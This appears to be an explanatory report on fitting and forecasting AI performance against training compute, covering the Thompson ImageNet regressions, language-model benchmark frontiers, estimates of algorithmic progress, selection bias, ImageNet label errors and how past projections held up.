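Llama 2 70B was much better than the regression predicts for its compute, but GPT-4.5 was somewhat worse. GPT-4.5 had the highest score of its period because it used so much compute, but on these figures it wasn't on the frontier in Zhang and colleagues' sense. "Frontier model" can mean the best model overall or the best for its compute, and the two can behave differently. From one record holder to the other, the log odds rose by 2.5 as compute grew by 3.7 powers of ten, or about 0.69 per tenfold increase.

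Among 122 models from major developers, the slope was also much steeper in the half with less compute. Ten times the compute added 1.10 to the log odds of a right answer in that half, but only 0.47 in the half with more. Doubling the odds takes about 4 times the compute at the first rate and 30 times at the second. If this difference is real, a forecaster who applied the overall slope to the largest models would be too optimistic.

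### Compute that outsiders have to guess

The difference may not be real, because compute estimates are least certain for the largest models. Mertens and colleagues took estimated parameter and token counts for 16 proprietary models from the website LifeArchitect.AI. Their figure for GPT-4.5, about 4 × 10^27 FLOP, is eight times the largest that Epoch AI lists for any model. Errors like this tend to flatten the slope, as with hardware burden on ImageNet.

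Different compute estimates can also change which models appear efficient. If GPT-4.5 had used 5 × 10^26 FLOP, the same as Grok 4, the regression would have predicted a score of about 81%, and GPT-4.5's actual 84.6% would have been above the curve instead of below it. Mertens and colleagues repeated their analysis without the LifeArchitect figures and reached the same broad conclusions, but excluding those figures removes many of the models that define the frontier.

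Zhang and colleagues avoid most of the guesswork by using open models, for which parameter and token counts are often public. Their main frontier therefore covers only open models, and the best closed models may lie above it. When they fitted the closed models with known or estimated compute, scores on GPQA Diamond, a subset of GPQA, were clearly related to compute, but scores on MATH Lvl 5 and a set of mock AIME problems were not.

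### Compute spent on the answer

One likely reason for the flat mathematics results is that the horizontal axis leaves out inference compute, which recent reasoning models use heavily to write out a long chain of intermediate steps before they answer. Mertens and colleagues excluded ten reasoning models for this reason. When they included these models, compute was still the main driver of frontier scores, but less dominant.

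McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, measured how much difference the budget for answering makes. Working mainly at the UK's AI Security Institute, they gave six models from OpenAI and Anthropic far more tokens than usual, along with repeated chances to submit an answer:

| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | Extended budget (tokens) | Average gain |
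|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 points |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 points |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | Up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 points |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | Up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 points |
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 points |

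The gains on the first two benchmarks varied widely between models, and the FrontierMath sample had only 12 problems. The scoring was also generous, because a run counted as a success if any of its submissions was correct, and in half of the runs the model received feedback after each attempt on whether it was right. On Humanity's Last Exam, the gain was 15.5 points with that feedback and 8.3 without it.

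McFadyen and colleagues found that newer models usually made better use of large answering budgets, so a larger budget can steepen the frontier as well as raise it. The slope would stay the same if every model gained the same amount in log odds. On FrontierMath, the two oldest models stopped improving early as the budget grew, while later ones mostly kept improving. Suppose that two models differ tenfold in training compute and score 30% and 40% on a small budget, but 32% and 55% on a large one. The log odds then rise by 0.44 per tenfold increase in training compute on the small budget and by 0.95 on the large one. Two forecasters using the same models and benchmark could therefore estimate different exponents just because they set different answering budgets. McFadyen and colleagues recommend reporting scores as a function of inference compute and comparing generations of models at matched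 budgets.

Post-training is also taking up a larger share of training compute. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) computed a frontier over the total compute for pretraining and reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and learns from the results. For each total budget, it used a fitted law to find the best model size and the best way to divide the compute. The best share for reinforcement learning rose from about 20% for a model with 50 million parameters to about 28% for one with 680 million. At 28%, counting only pretraining understates training compute by a factor of 1.4, which is small next to the other uncertainties. However, these models are tiny by current standards. If the share keeps rising with scale, a frontier plotted against pretraining compute alone will look steeper than one plotted against total training compute.

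## Can such a fit be read as the effect of compute?

A curve fitted to published models shows how error differs between models with different amounts of compute. It doesn't necessarily show how much a given model would improve with more compute, because models with more compute also tend to be newer, have more training data and come from teams with better methods. When Thompson and colleagues added publication year to their 2022 ImageNet regression, the exponent rose from 12.1 to 15.5. The fit without publication year therefore describes the field's progress better than it describes the effect of compute alone.

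### What else differs between the models

Let q be the quality of a model's algorithms and data, measured by how much compute it saves, in powers of ten. Then

log e = a − b × (log C + q)

where b is the effect of compute. A forecaster who can't observe q and regresses log e on log C gets a slope of size

b × (1 + k)

where k is the average rise in q for each tenfold rise in compute. If k is 0.25, a true exponent of 15 looks like 12. If well-funded teams use worse methods than others, k is negative and the exponent looks too high.

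Differences in q can be very large. In their regression on 809 language models, Mertens and colleagues found that compute explained 32% of the variation in MMLU-Pro scores. DeepSeek's models used compute 2.3 times as efficiently as those of small developers, and Microsoft's used it about 60 times as efficiently. Even among models from the same developer and period, a model at the 90th percentile of efficiency needed 1/41 as much compute as one at the 10th percentile to get the same score.

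Training data also varies. *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2022) extended the Thompson ImageNet data and divided the improvement between pairs of well-known models among algorithms, compute and data. It used Shapley values, which average over every order in which the three factors could change. Between AlexNet and ResNet-50, which were trained on the same images, algorithms accounted for 65% of the improvement and compute for 35%. Between AlexNet and ViT-e, a much larger and later model, the shares were 42% for algorithms, 44% for compute and 15% for data. The slope of a line fitted to compute alone therefore includes the effects of algorithms and data, to the extent that they rise with compute.

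Selective reporting can also bias the fitted line. Suppose journals publish only models with an error below 25%. Small models then appear only if they are unusually efficient, while large ones appear even if they are mediocre, so the published line is too flat and the exponent too high. Researchers also choose which published models to include. Erdil and Besiroglu took at most three models from each paper and excluded re-implementations of older models because they found the reported results unreliable. They also excluded models designed by automated architecture search, whereas Thompson and colleagues included them and counted the compute used in the search.

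### Adding the year

Both versions of the Thompson study include a regression with a year term, as a stand-in for better algorithms:

log e = a − b × log C − c × year

| Version | b without year | b with year | c | R² without year | R² with year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020, 51 models | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.04 | 0.43 | 0.55 |
| 2022, 80 models | 0.082 | 0.065 | 0.022 | 0.712 | 0.822 |

The study's claim that three years of algorithmic progress equal a tenfold increase in compute comes from dividing b by c. In the 2022 regression, ten times the compute lowers log error by 0.065 and each year lowers it by 0.022, so

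0.065 / 0.022 = 2.95 years

The 2020 coefficients give 0.11/0.04, or 2.75 years. Moving the year coefficient by its standard error of 0.01 in either direction gives a range of 2.2 to 3.7 years. The compute needed for a given error fell by a factor of about 2.2 a year on the 2022 figures and 2.3 on the 2020 figures.

The compute slope changed in one version and not the other because of how compute and date were related in the two samples. In least squares, the slope without the year equals the slope with it plus c times the average number of years by which models with ten times the compute came out later. For 2022,

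0.082 = 0.065 + 0.022 × 0.77

so models with ten times the compute came out about nine months later on average. In 2020 the slope stayed at 0.11 to two decimal places, so the average delay can't have been more than three or four months. The 2020 measure was the computation in a single pass, which is small in many recent models built for efficiency, and that may be why it had so little to do with date.

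At a fixed date, the 2022 exponent of 15.5 (95% interval 13.3 to 18.5) means that halving the error takes about 46,000 times the compute, compared with 4,400 times on the line without a year term. But a forecaster usually wants to know about models trained over several years, during which algorithms improve too. The answer then depends on how fast compute grows. These figures follow from the 2022 coefficients:

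| Growth in compute | Years to halve the error | Compute factor over that time | Effective exponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13.7 | 1 | |
| 2× a year | 7.2 | 150 | 7.2 |
| 5× a year | 4.5 | 1,300 | 10.4 |
| 10× a year | 3.5 | 2,900 | 11.5 |
| All at once | 0 | 46,000 | 15.5 |

Faster growth in compute reaches the target sooner but takes more compute, because algorithms have less time to improve. The simple line's exponent of 12.1 holds only if future tenfold increases in compute come with about nine months of other progress, as they did in the sample. At the fivefold annual growth of frontier language models, a tenfold increase takes 17 months.

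The table depends on the assumption that the year coefficient measures something that would continue if compute stopped growing. In the 2020 version, Thompson and colleagues were unsure of this. They suggested that algorithmic progress might help more with matching earlier performance than with setting new records, and that it might itself require more compute.

### How fast do algorithms improve?

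The annual factor of about 2.2 is close to other estimates for ImageNet. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020) found that the compute needed to match AlexNet fell 44-fold between 2012 and 2019, halving every 16 months. Erdil and Besiroglu put the halving time at nine months, with a 95% interval of about 4 to 25 months.

Part of that difference may come from the target. AlexNet's accuracy is low enough that an early model could reach it with more compute alone. Early methods might need almost unlimited compute to reach a harder target, so any later method that reaches it looks enormously more efficient. Erdil and Besiroglu estimated a halving time of 7.7 months for a target of 60% accuracy, 5.4 months for 84% and 0.7 months for 88%. In their model, accuracy is the product of one S-curve in compute and another in data, so the amount of data limits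 accuracy. Their coefficients put that limit at about 86% for 2012 methods trained on AlexNet's images, which would explain why the estimates become so extreme just above it. The Thompson regression can't show this effect, because a power law with a year term implies the same halving time at every target.

For language models, *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) estimated that compute efficiency improved 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023, or 2.8-fold a year. *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimated an improvement of about threefold a year from the falling price of running models at a given benchmark score. It used only open models, to limit the effect of competition, and divided out the fall in hardware prices. This second estimate is for the efficiency of running models, which needn't improve at the same rate as the efficiency of training them.

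Mertens and colleagues found that shared progress between their first and last periods had the same effect as a 7.5-fold increase in compute. The midpoints of those periods are about 1.6 years apart, so this is roughly 3.5-fold a year. But the coefficient is 0.702 for the middle period and 0.692 for the last, so all the measured progress came between the first and middle periods, and a steady annual rate describes it poorly.

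The highest estimate comes from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit. For each level of capability, it tracks the models that reached that level with less compute than any model before them.

| Estimate | What it follows | Annual fall in compute needed |
|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and Brown | AlexNet-level accuracy | 1.7× |
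| Thompson and colleagues, 2022 | Average ImageNet model | 2.2× |
| Erdil and Besiroglu | ImageNet models, with data separate | 2.5× (1.4× to 10×) |
| *Algorithmic progress in language models* | Language-model loss | 2.8× |
| Mertens and colleagues | Average MMLU-Pro score | 3.5× |
| MIRI | Cheapest model at each capability level | 60× |

*The Closing Window* (2026) likewise gives a range of 3 to 60 times a year for current estimates. Much of the gap probably comes from tracking the model that used the least compute instead of the average one. In Mertens and colleagues' data, the least compute a major developer used to reach a score of 15% fell 50-fold, or nearly 8,000-fold with small developers included. The shared factor was only 7.5. A record for low compute, like a record for high scores, depends partly on how many models people tried.

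The year term also doesn't show where the improvement comes from. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* argues that better data may account for most of what researchers call algorithmic progress. It adds that relaxing some statistical assumptions could change some estimates by nearly a factor of ten.

### Gains that grow with scale

A year term moves the whole line down by the same amount at every level of compute. This is right only if a new method saves the same share of compute in a small model as in a large one. Suppose that an old method has a loss above the floor of K × C^(−s), and a new one K′ × C^(−s′). The factor by which the new method saves compute is then proportional to

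C^(1 − s/s′)

If the exponents s and s′ are equal, the saving is constant. If they are 0.08 and 0.10, it grows by a factor of 1.6 with every tenfold increase in compute.

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, looked for such differences in controlled experiments. (Neil Thompson co-authored both this paper and the Mertens study.) They first swapped components of a small transformer one at a time and measured how much compute each version needed to reach the same loss. Most of the changes cut the compute needed by less than a factor of two. All of them together, including the move to transformers from LSTMs, an older type of network that reads text one token at a time, cut it by a factor of 7.9. Multiplying the separate savings gives 21.7, so estimates built up from individual innovations can be too high.

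They then trained both types of network at a range of sizes. The transformer's advantage was 7.9-fold at an easy target loss but 29-fold at a harder one. The changes made to transformers since 2017 barely altered the slope. Extending the curves to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, their figure for 2023 training runs, gave a total saving of 3,360-fold over LSTMs:

| Source of the saving | Factor | Grows with scale? |
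|---|---|---|
| LSTM to early transformer | 352 | Yes |
| Better balance of model size and data | 3.7 | Yes |
| Other changes | 2.6 | No |

The first two make up 88% of the total on a logarithmic scale. At small scale, Gundlach and colleagues could account for less than a 100-fold saving, even with generous allowances for innovations they didn't test. But their largest transformer had only 29 million parameters, so the figure of 352 is extrapolated from much smaller models and is sensitive to the LSTM exponent. Better-tuned LSTMs might also have scaled better.

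Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* describes a literature review that also found that the largest past advances needed large amounts of compute to develop and validate. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* gives the example of a method that reduces the compute needed by a factor of 2 at 10¹⁵ FLOP and by a factor of 1,000 at 10²⁵ FLOP. Researchers who tested it only at the smaller scale would have no idea how valuable it is at the larger one.

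The evidence from recent published models is mixed. Mertens and colleagues tested whether the compute slope changed between 2022 and 2025 and found no significant difference, which agrees with the finding that post-2017 changes did not affect the slope. But when they split 122 models from major developers by compute, the coefficients imply that shared progress amounted to a factor of 1.7 in the lower half and 51 in the upper half. The upper half's factor is so high largely because its compute slope is flat, which may be due to inaccurate compute estimates. With the slope for all 122 models, the factor would be 8.

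If gains do depend on scale, the measured rate of algorithmic progress depends on the method chosen for comparison. Gundlach and colleagues imagine a series of ever-larger transformers that all use mixture-of-experts, a design in which only part of the network works on each token. The efficiency of these models grows by 63% a year when measured against LSTMs, but the same models stay a constant factor of two more efficient than ordinary transformers.

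*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) argues that a separate year term is also the wrong model in that case. In the extreme alternative it describes, better algorithms raise capability only while there is enough compute to use them, so if compute stopped growing, capability would eventually stop growing too. The first row of the growth table, where error halves in 13.7 years with no extra compute, would then be too optimistic. A forecaster could allow for this by adding a term for year multiplied by log compute, but estimating it would require models from many dates at every level of compute, and the record consists mostly of small early models and large recent ones.

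### When good algorithms attract compute

A year term can't remove differences between teams in the same year. Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, points out that developers choose how much compute and data to use after seeing how well their methods work in small experiments. So k, in the notation above, may still be nonzero among models of the same date.

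k could be positive or negative. It would be positive if the teams with the most data and compute also have the best engineers, as they may. But a team with much better algorithms might not bother to scale up, because it can beat its competitors with a modest model, and that would make k negative. For the 2022 ImageNet regression, the true exponent at a fixed date would be 18.6 instead of 15.5 if k were 0.2, and 12.4 if k were −0.2.

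The estimated rate of algorithmic progress moves the opposite way, since the regression divides the same improvement between compute and algorithms. Whitfill simulated this with the dataset sizes and dates from *Algorithmic progress in language models* and a true rate of 45% a year. The regression estimated 16.5% when the correlation between data and hidden quality was 0.5, and 93% when it was −0.5.

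Some evidence suggests a large bias. The exponent on training data is about 0.37 in controlled experiments, but *Algorithmic progress in language models* estimated about 0.04 from published models. If selection caused the whole difference, the estimated rate of progress would be about nine times too high. Whitfill calls this a first-pass argument because the two kinds of study differ in many other ways. The original paper attributes the gap to the scale of the models in its data. Whitfill recommends experiments, or finding something that changes how much compute teams use without affecting the quality of their algorithms. A chip shortage that hit some teams at random would be an example.

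### Turning the regression around

All the Thompson exponents come from regressing error on compute and then solving the equation for compute. A forecaster could instead regress log compute on log error, which minimises the squared gaps in log compute. When the points scatter, the two methods give different lines.

Let r be the correlation between log error and log compute, and s_e and s_C their standard deviations. The slope of error on compute is r × s_e/s_C, and the slope of compute on error is r × s_C/s_e. Their product is r², which equals R² in a regression with one explanatory variable. It follows that

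exponent from compute on error = R² × exponent from error on compute

Thompson and colleagues did not run the second regression. The reversed exponents here are a new calculation from their published values:

| Version | Exponent, error on compute | R² | Exponent, compute on error | Compute factor to halve the error, reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 9 | 0.43 | 3.9 | 15 |
| 2022 | 12.1 | 0.712 | 8.6 | 390 |

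The original regression estimates the error to expect from a given amount of compute. Solving it for compute gives the budget at which the average model would reach a target error. The reversed regression estimates how much compute a model with a given error probably used. Epoch AI faces this problem when it infers undisclosed compute from benchmark scores. A model with an unusually low error probably had good algorithms as well as a lot of compute, so the best guess of its compute is lower than the budget obtained from the original regression.

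For an error of 5%, the planner's answer from the 2022 data is about 160 million times AlexNet's operations, and the detective's is about 2 million times. This 80-fold difference is much larger than the sixfold difference between the mean and the 10% quantile. The detective's answer also assumes that future models have the same mix of compute and quality as the 80 in the sample, which is hard to justify for an error that none of them reached. A forecast of the compute required should therefore use the original direction.

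The reversed exponent is still useful as a bound. The reversed regression would recover the true exponent if errors in the compute figures caused all the scatter, and the original regression would recover it if differences between models did. If both contributed, and both kinds of scatter were unrelated to true compute, the exponent lies between 8.6 and 12.1 for the 2022 data and between 3.9 and 9 for the 2020 data. The lower end of the 2020 range is close to the theoretical minimum of 4 because of the low R², so it doesn't support the theory.

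### Controlled runs or published models?

A more basic objection is that researchers shouldn't estimate the effect of compute from published models at all. Gwern Branwen made this argument on the Alignment Forum in 2020, complaining that Thompson and colleagues had used scattered results from the literature and ignored precise experiments on scaling up fixed architectures. In a controlled experiment, researchers train one type of model at several sizes with the same data and methods, so date, team and publication can't affect the slope.

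Thompson and colleagues replied in their 2022 revision that experiments cover only the designs researchers try, while a comparison of published models also captures innovation across the field. If so, the field should improve faster with compute than any single family of models, yet NASNet improves faster than the field, with an exponent of only 5.3. They attribute this to the poor performance of NASNet's small models, and illustrate the problem with an imaginary model that is useless if its training is one operation short. That last operation would greatly reduce the model's error, but nobody would expect the next one to help as much.

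They are right that a slope from a badly tuned family is a poor guide, but controlled experiments can avoid bad tuning. Hoffmann and colleagues looked for the best balance of model size and data at each compute budget, so their small models weren't just cut-down versions of a large one. Researchers can also fit a curve to the small runs and check its prediction on a larger run, which tests scaling up directly. No large NASNet beat the record, but this is only indirect evidence against NASNet, since its designers may have moved on to something else.

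EfficientNet's slope is close to the field's (12.3 against 12.2), which is encouraging, but it is only one family. The match could also be a coincidence, because later algorithms make the field's slope steeper and noisy compute figures make it flatter, and these errors could offset each other.

Gwern's objection is correct about the effect of compute. But controlled experiments have a serious gap of their own when used to forecast the field. Gundlach and colleagues' extrapolation implies that a forecaster in 2017 with a perfect scaling law for LSTMs would have overestimated the compute needed for 2023 performance by a factor of more than 3,000, and no experiment on LSTMs could have revealed this error.

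A forecaster can combine the two kinds of evidence by taking the compute slope from controlled runs, using it to subtract the effect of compute from published models' results, and regressing what remains on date. Under Whitfill's assumptions, this removes the selection bias from the estimate of algorithmic progress, because the hidden differences in quality are unrelated to date. It doesn't solve the problem of gains that grow with scale, so the forecaster would still need controlled runs of both old and new methods at several sizes.

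## How have forecasts from these fits held up?

Between 2020 and 2022, the best ImageNet error fell from 11.5% to 9%, with far less compute than either 2020 projection required. Progress then stalled, and no model appears to have met any of the targets in either version of the Thompson study. Forecasts of language models' average scores have been fairly accurate over short extrapolations, but forecasts for single tasks have been much worse.

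### The 2020 curves and the 2022 record

The 9% result came from CoCa, a Google model with 2.1 billion parameters that learns from images paired with text. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *CoCa*, reported an accuracy of 91.0% on ImageNet. The main training run took about five days on 2,048 TPUv4 chips. Each chip can do at most 275 trillion operations per second, so the hardware burden was about

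2,048 × 275 × 10^12 × 432,000 seconds = 2.4 × 10^23 FLOP

Epoch AI estimates CoCa's training compute at 7.3 × 10^22 FLOP, which is 30% of that capacity. A direct count gives a similar figure. CoCa was trained on 500,000 batches of 65,536 image-text pairs, and its image encoder has a billion parameters and turns each image into 256 tokens. The approximation 6 × parameters × tokens gives about 5 × 10^22 FLOP for the encoder alone.

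The 2020 projections are in hardware burden, so the matching figure for CoCa is 2.4 × 10^23. This table applies the 2020 ImageNet equations to CoCa, using the slopes that best reproduce the published projections (0.073 for the power law and 0.867 for the reciprocal-log form):

| Form | Compute for 9% error (FLOP) | Multiple of CoCa's hardware burden | Predicted error at CoCa's hardware burden |
|---|---|---|---|
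| Power law | 5 × 10^24 | 20 | 11.2% |
| Reciprocal-log | 4 × 10^26 | 1,600 | 12.0% |

Both curves were too pessimistic. They overestimated error by only two or three percentage points, but overestimated the compute needed to reach the actual error by factors of 20 and 1,600.

CoCa's log error is 0.10 below the power-law line, which is within the normal scatter, since the typical gap for the 13 models in that fit was 0.11. Its distance from the reciprocal-log curve is more than twice the typical gap. With both fits on the same scale, CoCa's result was between three and four times as probable under the power law. This is modest evidence from a single model. CoCa is also in this test because it held the record, and a record holder will usually beat a line that follows the average.

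The only 2020 fit of the semi-log form is to the computation in a single pass, not to hardware burden. At the higher of its two image resolutions, CoCa's encoder needs about 2 × 10^12 FLOP per image, roughly 1,500 times as much as AlexNet. The semi-log equation predicts that 9% error requires 4,600 times AlexNet's computation, and the corresponding power law predicts 74,000 times. The semi-log form came closer, but computation per pass doesn't account for how long a model trains. CoCa processed 33 billion images in its main training run, hundreds of times as many as AlexNet.

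### The largest vision models

The semi-log form does much worse when compute covers the whole training run. The table compares CoCa's main rivals with the three 2022 lines, using accuracies listed by Yu and colleagues and compute estimates from Epoch AI. For AlexNet, it uses Epoch AI's figure of 4.7 × 10^17 FLOP. It also includes NoisyStudent, the best model of early 2020, and SwinV2-G, a 2021 Microsoft model with a reported accuracy of 90.2%.

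| Model | Compute (FLOP) | Actual error | Power law, mean | Power law, 10% quantile | Semi-log, mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SwinV2-G | 1.1 × 10^21 | 9.8% | 12.4% | 11.0% | 12.0% |
| NoisyStudent | 2.6 × 10^22 | 11.5% | 9.6% | 8.4% | 7.4% |
| ALIGN | 2.6 × 10^22 | 11.4% | 9.6% | 8.4% | 7.4% |
| CoAtNet | 4.3 × 10^22 | 9.1% | 9.2% | 8.1% | 6.7% |
| Meta Pseudo Labels | 4.8 × 10^22 | 9.8% | 9.1% | 8.0% | 6.6% |
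| Florence | 4.8 × 10^22 | 9.9% | 9.1% | 8.0% | 6.6% |
| ViT-G/14 | 5.8 × 10^22 | 9.5% | 9.0% | 7.9% | 6.3% |
| CoCa | 7.3 × 10^22 | 9.0% | 8.8% | 7.7% | 6.0% |

The seven models with the most compute all have at least 2.4 points more error than the semi-log line predicts, and most are within a point of the average power law. The two forms separate at high compute, so this comparison is better evidence against the semi-log shape than the difference in R² was. Some of these models were probably in the 2022 sample, so it isn't a true forecast test.

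None of the seven reaches the 10% quantile line. CoCa had the best score of its time but was about average for its compute, much like GPT-4.5 among language models. SwinV2-G is well below the quantile line, if the estimate of its compute is right. A forecast of the next record based on the quantile line would have been too optimistic by more than a point.

### Estimates that moved by powers of ten

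The hundredfold fall in the power-law estimate for 5% error on ImageNet was small beside the changes for object detection and named-entity recognition. These are the power-law projections of Thompson and colleagues in 2020, converted from gigaflops, beside those in their 2022 revision:

| Target | 2020 projection (FLOP) | 2022 projection (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, 5% error | 10^28 | 10^26 |
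| MS COCO, 30% error | 10^32 | 10^23 |
| MS COCO, 10% error | 10^53 | 10^31 |
| CoNLL 2003, 2% error | 10^52 | 10^39 |
| CoNLL 2003, 1% error | 10^70 | 10^50 |

The compute forecast for reaching the 30% target on COCO fell by nine powers of ten in two years, from about 200,000 times Grok 4's compute to about that of a large vision model. Better detectors can't explain a drop that large. Most of it came from the scaling exponent, which fell from around 50 in the first version to 16 in the second, after the researchers had changed the sample. An exponent of 50 means a slope of only 0.02, so a small error in the slope greatly changes forecasts beyond the data.

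On ImageNet, the line shifted and became steeper between 2020 and 2022. The 2022 line predicts that reaching 11.5% error takes about 1/16 of the compute that the 2020 line predicted. The fraction is about 1/180 at 5% error and about 1/20,000 at 1%. By the study's estimate, three years of better algorithms are equivalent to a tenfold increase in compute, so two years should account for a factor of about five. The rest of the drop at 5% reflects a different sample, which grew from 13 models to 104, most of them with estimated hardware burdens.

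The 2020 projections were given as single powers of ten, without a range, although the regression table showed that the ImageNet fit was uncertain. Its slope had a standard error of 0.02. If the fitted line pivots around the average of its 13 models, making it steeper by one standard error lowers the compute projected for 9% error from 5 × 10^24 to 4 × 10^23 FLOP, which is less than twice CoCa's hardware burden. Making it flatter by the same amount raises the projection to 4 × 10^26 FLOP.

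A projection therefore needs a date as well as an interval, because it reflects only the models published by then. Better algorithms will tend to lower later estimates. But a forecaster shouldn't assume that estimates will fall another hundredfold in the next two years, because much of the last drop came from correcting a poorly measured slope, and another such correction could raise or lower them.

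### Where the benchmarks stand

Extrapolating from recent gains in 2021 would have predicted a best ImageNet error of 5% by 2025, but that didn't happen. Codesota's *CoCa (ViT-G/14)*, a page on an unofficial benchmark tracker, still ranked CoCa first in 2026. The tracker covers only ten ImageNet models, so it could be missing a somewhat better one, but reaching 5% would mean nearly halving CoCa's error.

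Researchers still use ImageNet, though mostly for narrower comparisons. *Xray-Visual Models* (2026) reports a record accuracy of 89.3% for linear probing, in which researchers freeze a trained model and fit only a linear classifier on top. CoCa reached 90.6% with a frozen encoder in 2022, but it also trained a pooling layer, so the two results aren't directly comparable. *ViT-5* (2026) trained models from scratch on only ImageNet images and reached 86.0%, compared with 85.5% for the best earlier model it lists. An error of 14% is a strong result for a model trained without the billions of extra images that CoCa used.

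The stall doesn't confirm the power law, because nobody has used as much compute on image classification as Thompson and colleagues estimated 5% error would require. Epoch AI notes that vision models never caught up with language models in compute after 2020, and that the largest models now combine both. ViT-22B, a large image model from 2023, used 1.9 × 10^23 FLOP, about 1/450 of the 2022 power-law figure for 5% error. Three multimodal models in the same table (GPT-4.5, Grok 3 and Grok 4) exceed that figure, but their developers trained them as general assistants, so their results don't show what the same compute would achieve in a model built for ImageNet.

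For the other benchmarks, the two versions of the study record this progress:

| Benchmark | Best error, 2020 | Best error, 2022 | Easiest target |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 11.5% | 9.0% | 5% |
| MS COCO | 46.7% | 36.7% | 30% |
| SQuAD 1.1 | 4.6% (F1) | 9.4% (exact match) | 2% |
| CoNLL 2003 | 6.5% | 5.4% | 2% |

The 2022 projections for COCO start from a slightly older best error of 38.7%. A later detector, Co-DETR, reached an average precision of 66.0% in 2023, according to Zong, Song and Liu's *DETRs with Collaborative Hybrid Assignments Training*. That is an error of 34%, still four points above the target.

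The SQuAD projection seems to have got worse because Thompson and colleagues switched from F1, which gives partial credit for answers that overlap with the correct one, to exact match, which gives none. Humans score 91.2% on F1 but only 82.3% on exact match, and the best model of 2022 made about half as many exact-match errors as people do. The target stayed at 2% error but became much harder to reach, so the SQuAD projections from the two years can't be compared.

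### Wrong labels put a floor under ImageNet

A model can also lose points because the official answer is wrong. Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, used an algorithm to flag ImageNet validation images whose labels looked wrong, then asked crowd workers to check them. The workers did not accept the original label as the only right answer for 2,916 of the 50,000 images, or 5.8%. The true share could be higher, because nobody checked the images the algorithm didn't flag.

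Let m be the share of wrong labels, t the model's error on correctly labelled images, and g the chance that it gives the same wrong answer as the label. Then

measured error = (1 − m) × t + m × (1 − g)

A perfect classifier has t = 0 and g = 0, so its measured error is m. With m at 5.8%, it would miss even the 5% target. But 5.8% may be too high, because in some of the 2,916 cases the original label was one of two correct answers, or the workers disagreed. The workers agreed that the label was wrong for about 1,700 images, or 3.4%. With m at 3.4%, a perfect classifier could reach the 5% target but not 1%.

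A model can get below this floor by learning to reproduce the labellers' mistakes. The training labels come from the same process as the test labels, so if people regularly confused two breeds of dog, a model may learn to confuse them too. To reach 1% error with otherwise perfect answers, it would have to reproduce 71% of the wrong labels if m is 3.4%, or 83% if m is 5.8%. Its score would then partly measure how well it predicted labelling mistakes.

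The floor also affects how much compute it takes to reach 5% error. On the 2022 power law for network operations, going from 9% to 5% takes about 1,200 times the compute. If an error of 3% is irreducible, the part above that floor has to fall from 6% to 2%. This takes about 60,000 times the compute if the new curve has the same slope as the old one at the average model's error. No amount of compute would bring the error down to 1% unless the model learned the mistakes.

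Recent results are consistent with a floor but don't establish one. Training on 100 billion examples has brought only tiny gains on established benchmarks, which could also mean that models learn little about ImageNet's classes from the extra examples.

### Tests on language models

Benchmarks for language models allow better tests, because researchers can fit a curve to some models and check it on larger ones. Owen (2024) did this in *How Predictable Is Language Model Benchmark Performance?*, using published results from eleven model architectures spanning five powers of ten in compute. For a tenfold increase in compute, forecasts of the average score on BIG-Bench Hard were off by a mean of 6 percentage points, and forecasts for individual BIG-Bench tasks were off by 18 points.

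Averaging helps because a task that improves early can offset one that improves late, but it only cancels errors that differ between tasks. If the forecasts for BIG-Bench Hard's 23 tasks each missed by 18 points independently, the average would be off by only about 4 points. The observed error is larger, which suggests that the forecasts tend to miss in the same direction across tasks, as they would if a whole model were better or worse than its compute implied.

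These results are no longer a guide to current models, but the difference between averages and single tasks has persisted. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) re-examined existing data on 46 tasks and found a smooth, predictable relationship between a model's loss on ordinary text and its task score for only 18 of them (39%). On the others, scores got worse as loss improved, changed direction, jumped suddenly, were too noisy, or showed no trend. Seemingly harmless changes, such as measuring loss on a different collection of text, could change the pattern.

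That failure rate doesn't necessarily conflict with the accurate short-range forecasts of Krajewski and colleagues, because the two groups selected their data differently. Krajewski and colleagues chose their benchmarks and left out runs that scored close to chance, whereas Lourie and colleagues counted every task in their collection, including ones that small models could barely do. Forecasters should therefore expect many failures if they must name a task in advance, and results closer to those of Krajewski and colleagues if they can wait until the task shows a clear signal.

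The reliability of a forecast also depends on how far it extrapolates. In the 2022 projection, 5% error on ImageNet required 567 times the compute used to reach the best error at the time. That is well beyond the roughly hundredfold range in which the 2025 study of generative evaluations found forecasts to be reliable. The projection for 1% error extrapolated much further.

### Wrong curve or better algorithms?

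A forecast can fail because the curve has the wrong shape or because algorithms improved after the fit. Tests on models that share a training recipe rule out the second cause, so any error in forecasting a larger run must come from the curve or from noise. In Krajewski and colleagues' tests, the choice of fitting method alone could triple the average error.

If newer models beat an old curve at a level of compute it already covered, extrapolation didn't cause the forecast error. Zhang and colleagues' mathematics frontier moved this way, so a different curve shape wouldn't have fixed the forecast. Similarly, SwinV2-G came two years after NoisyStudent and had a lower error on ImageNet with an estimated 1/24 of the compute. But ALIGN used about as much compute as NoisyStudent and did no better, so the gains were uneven.

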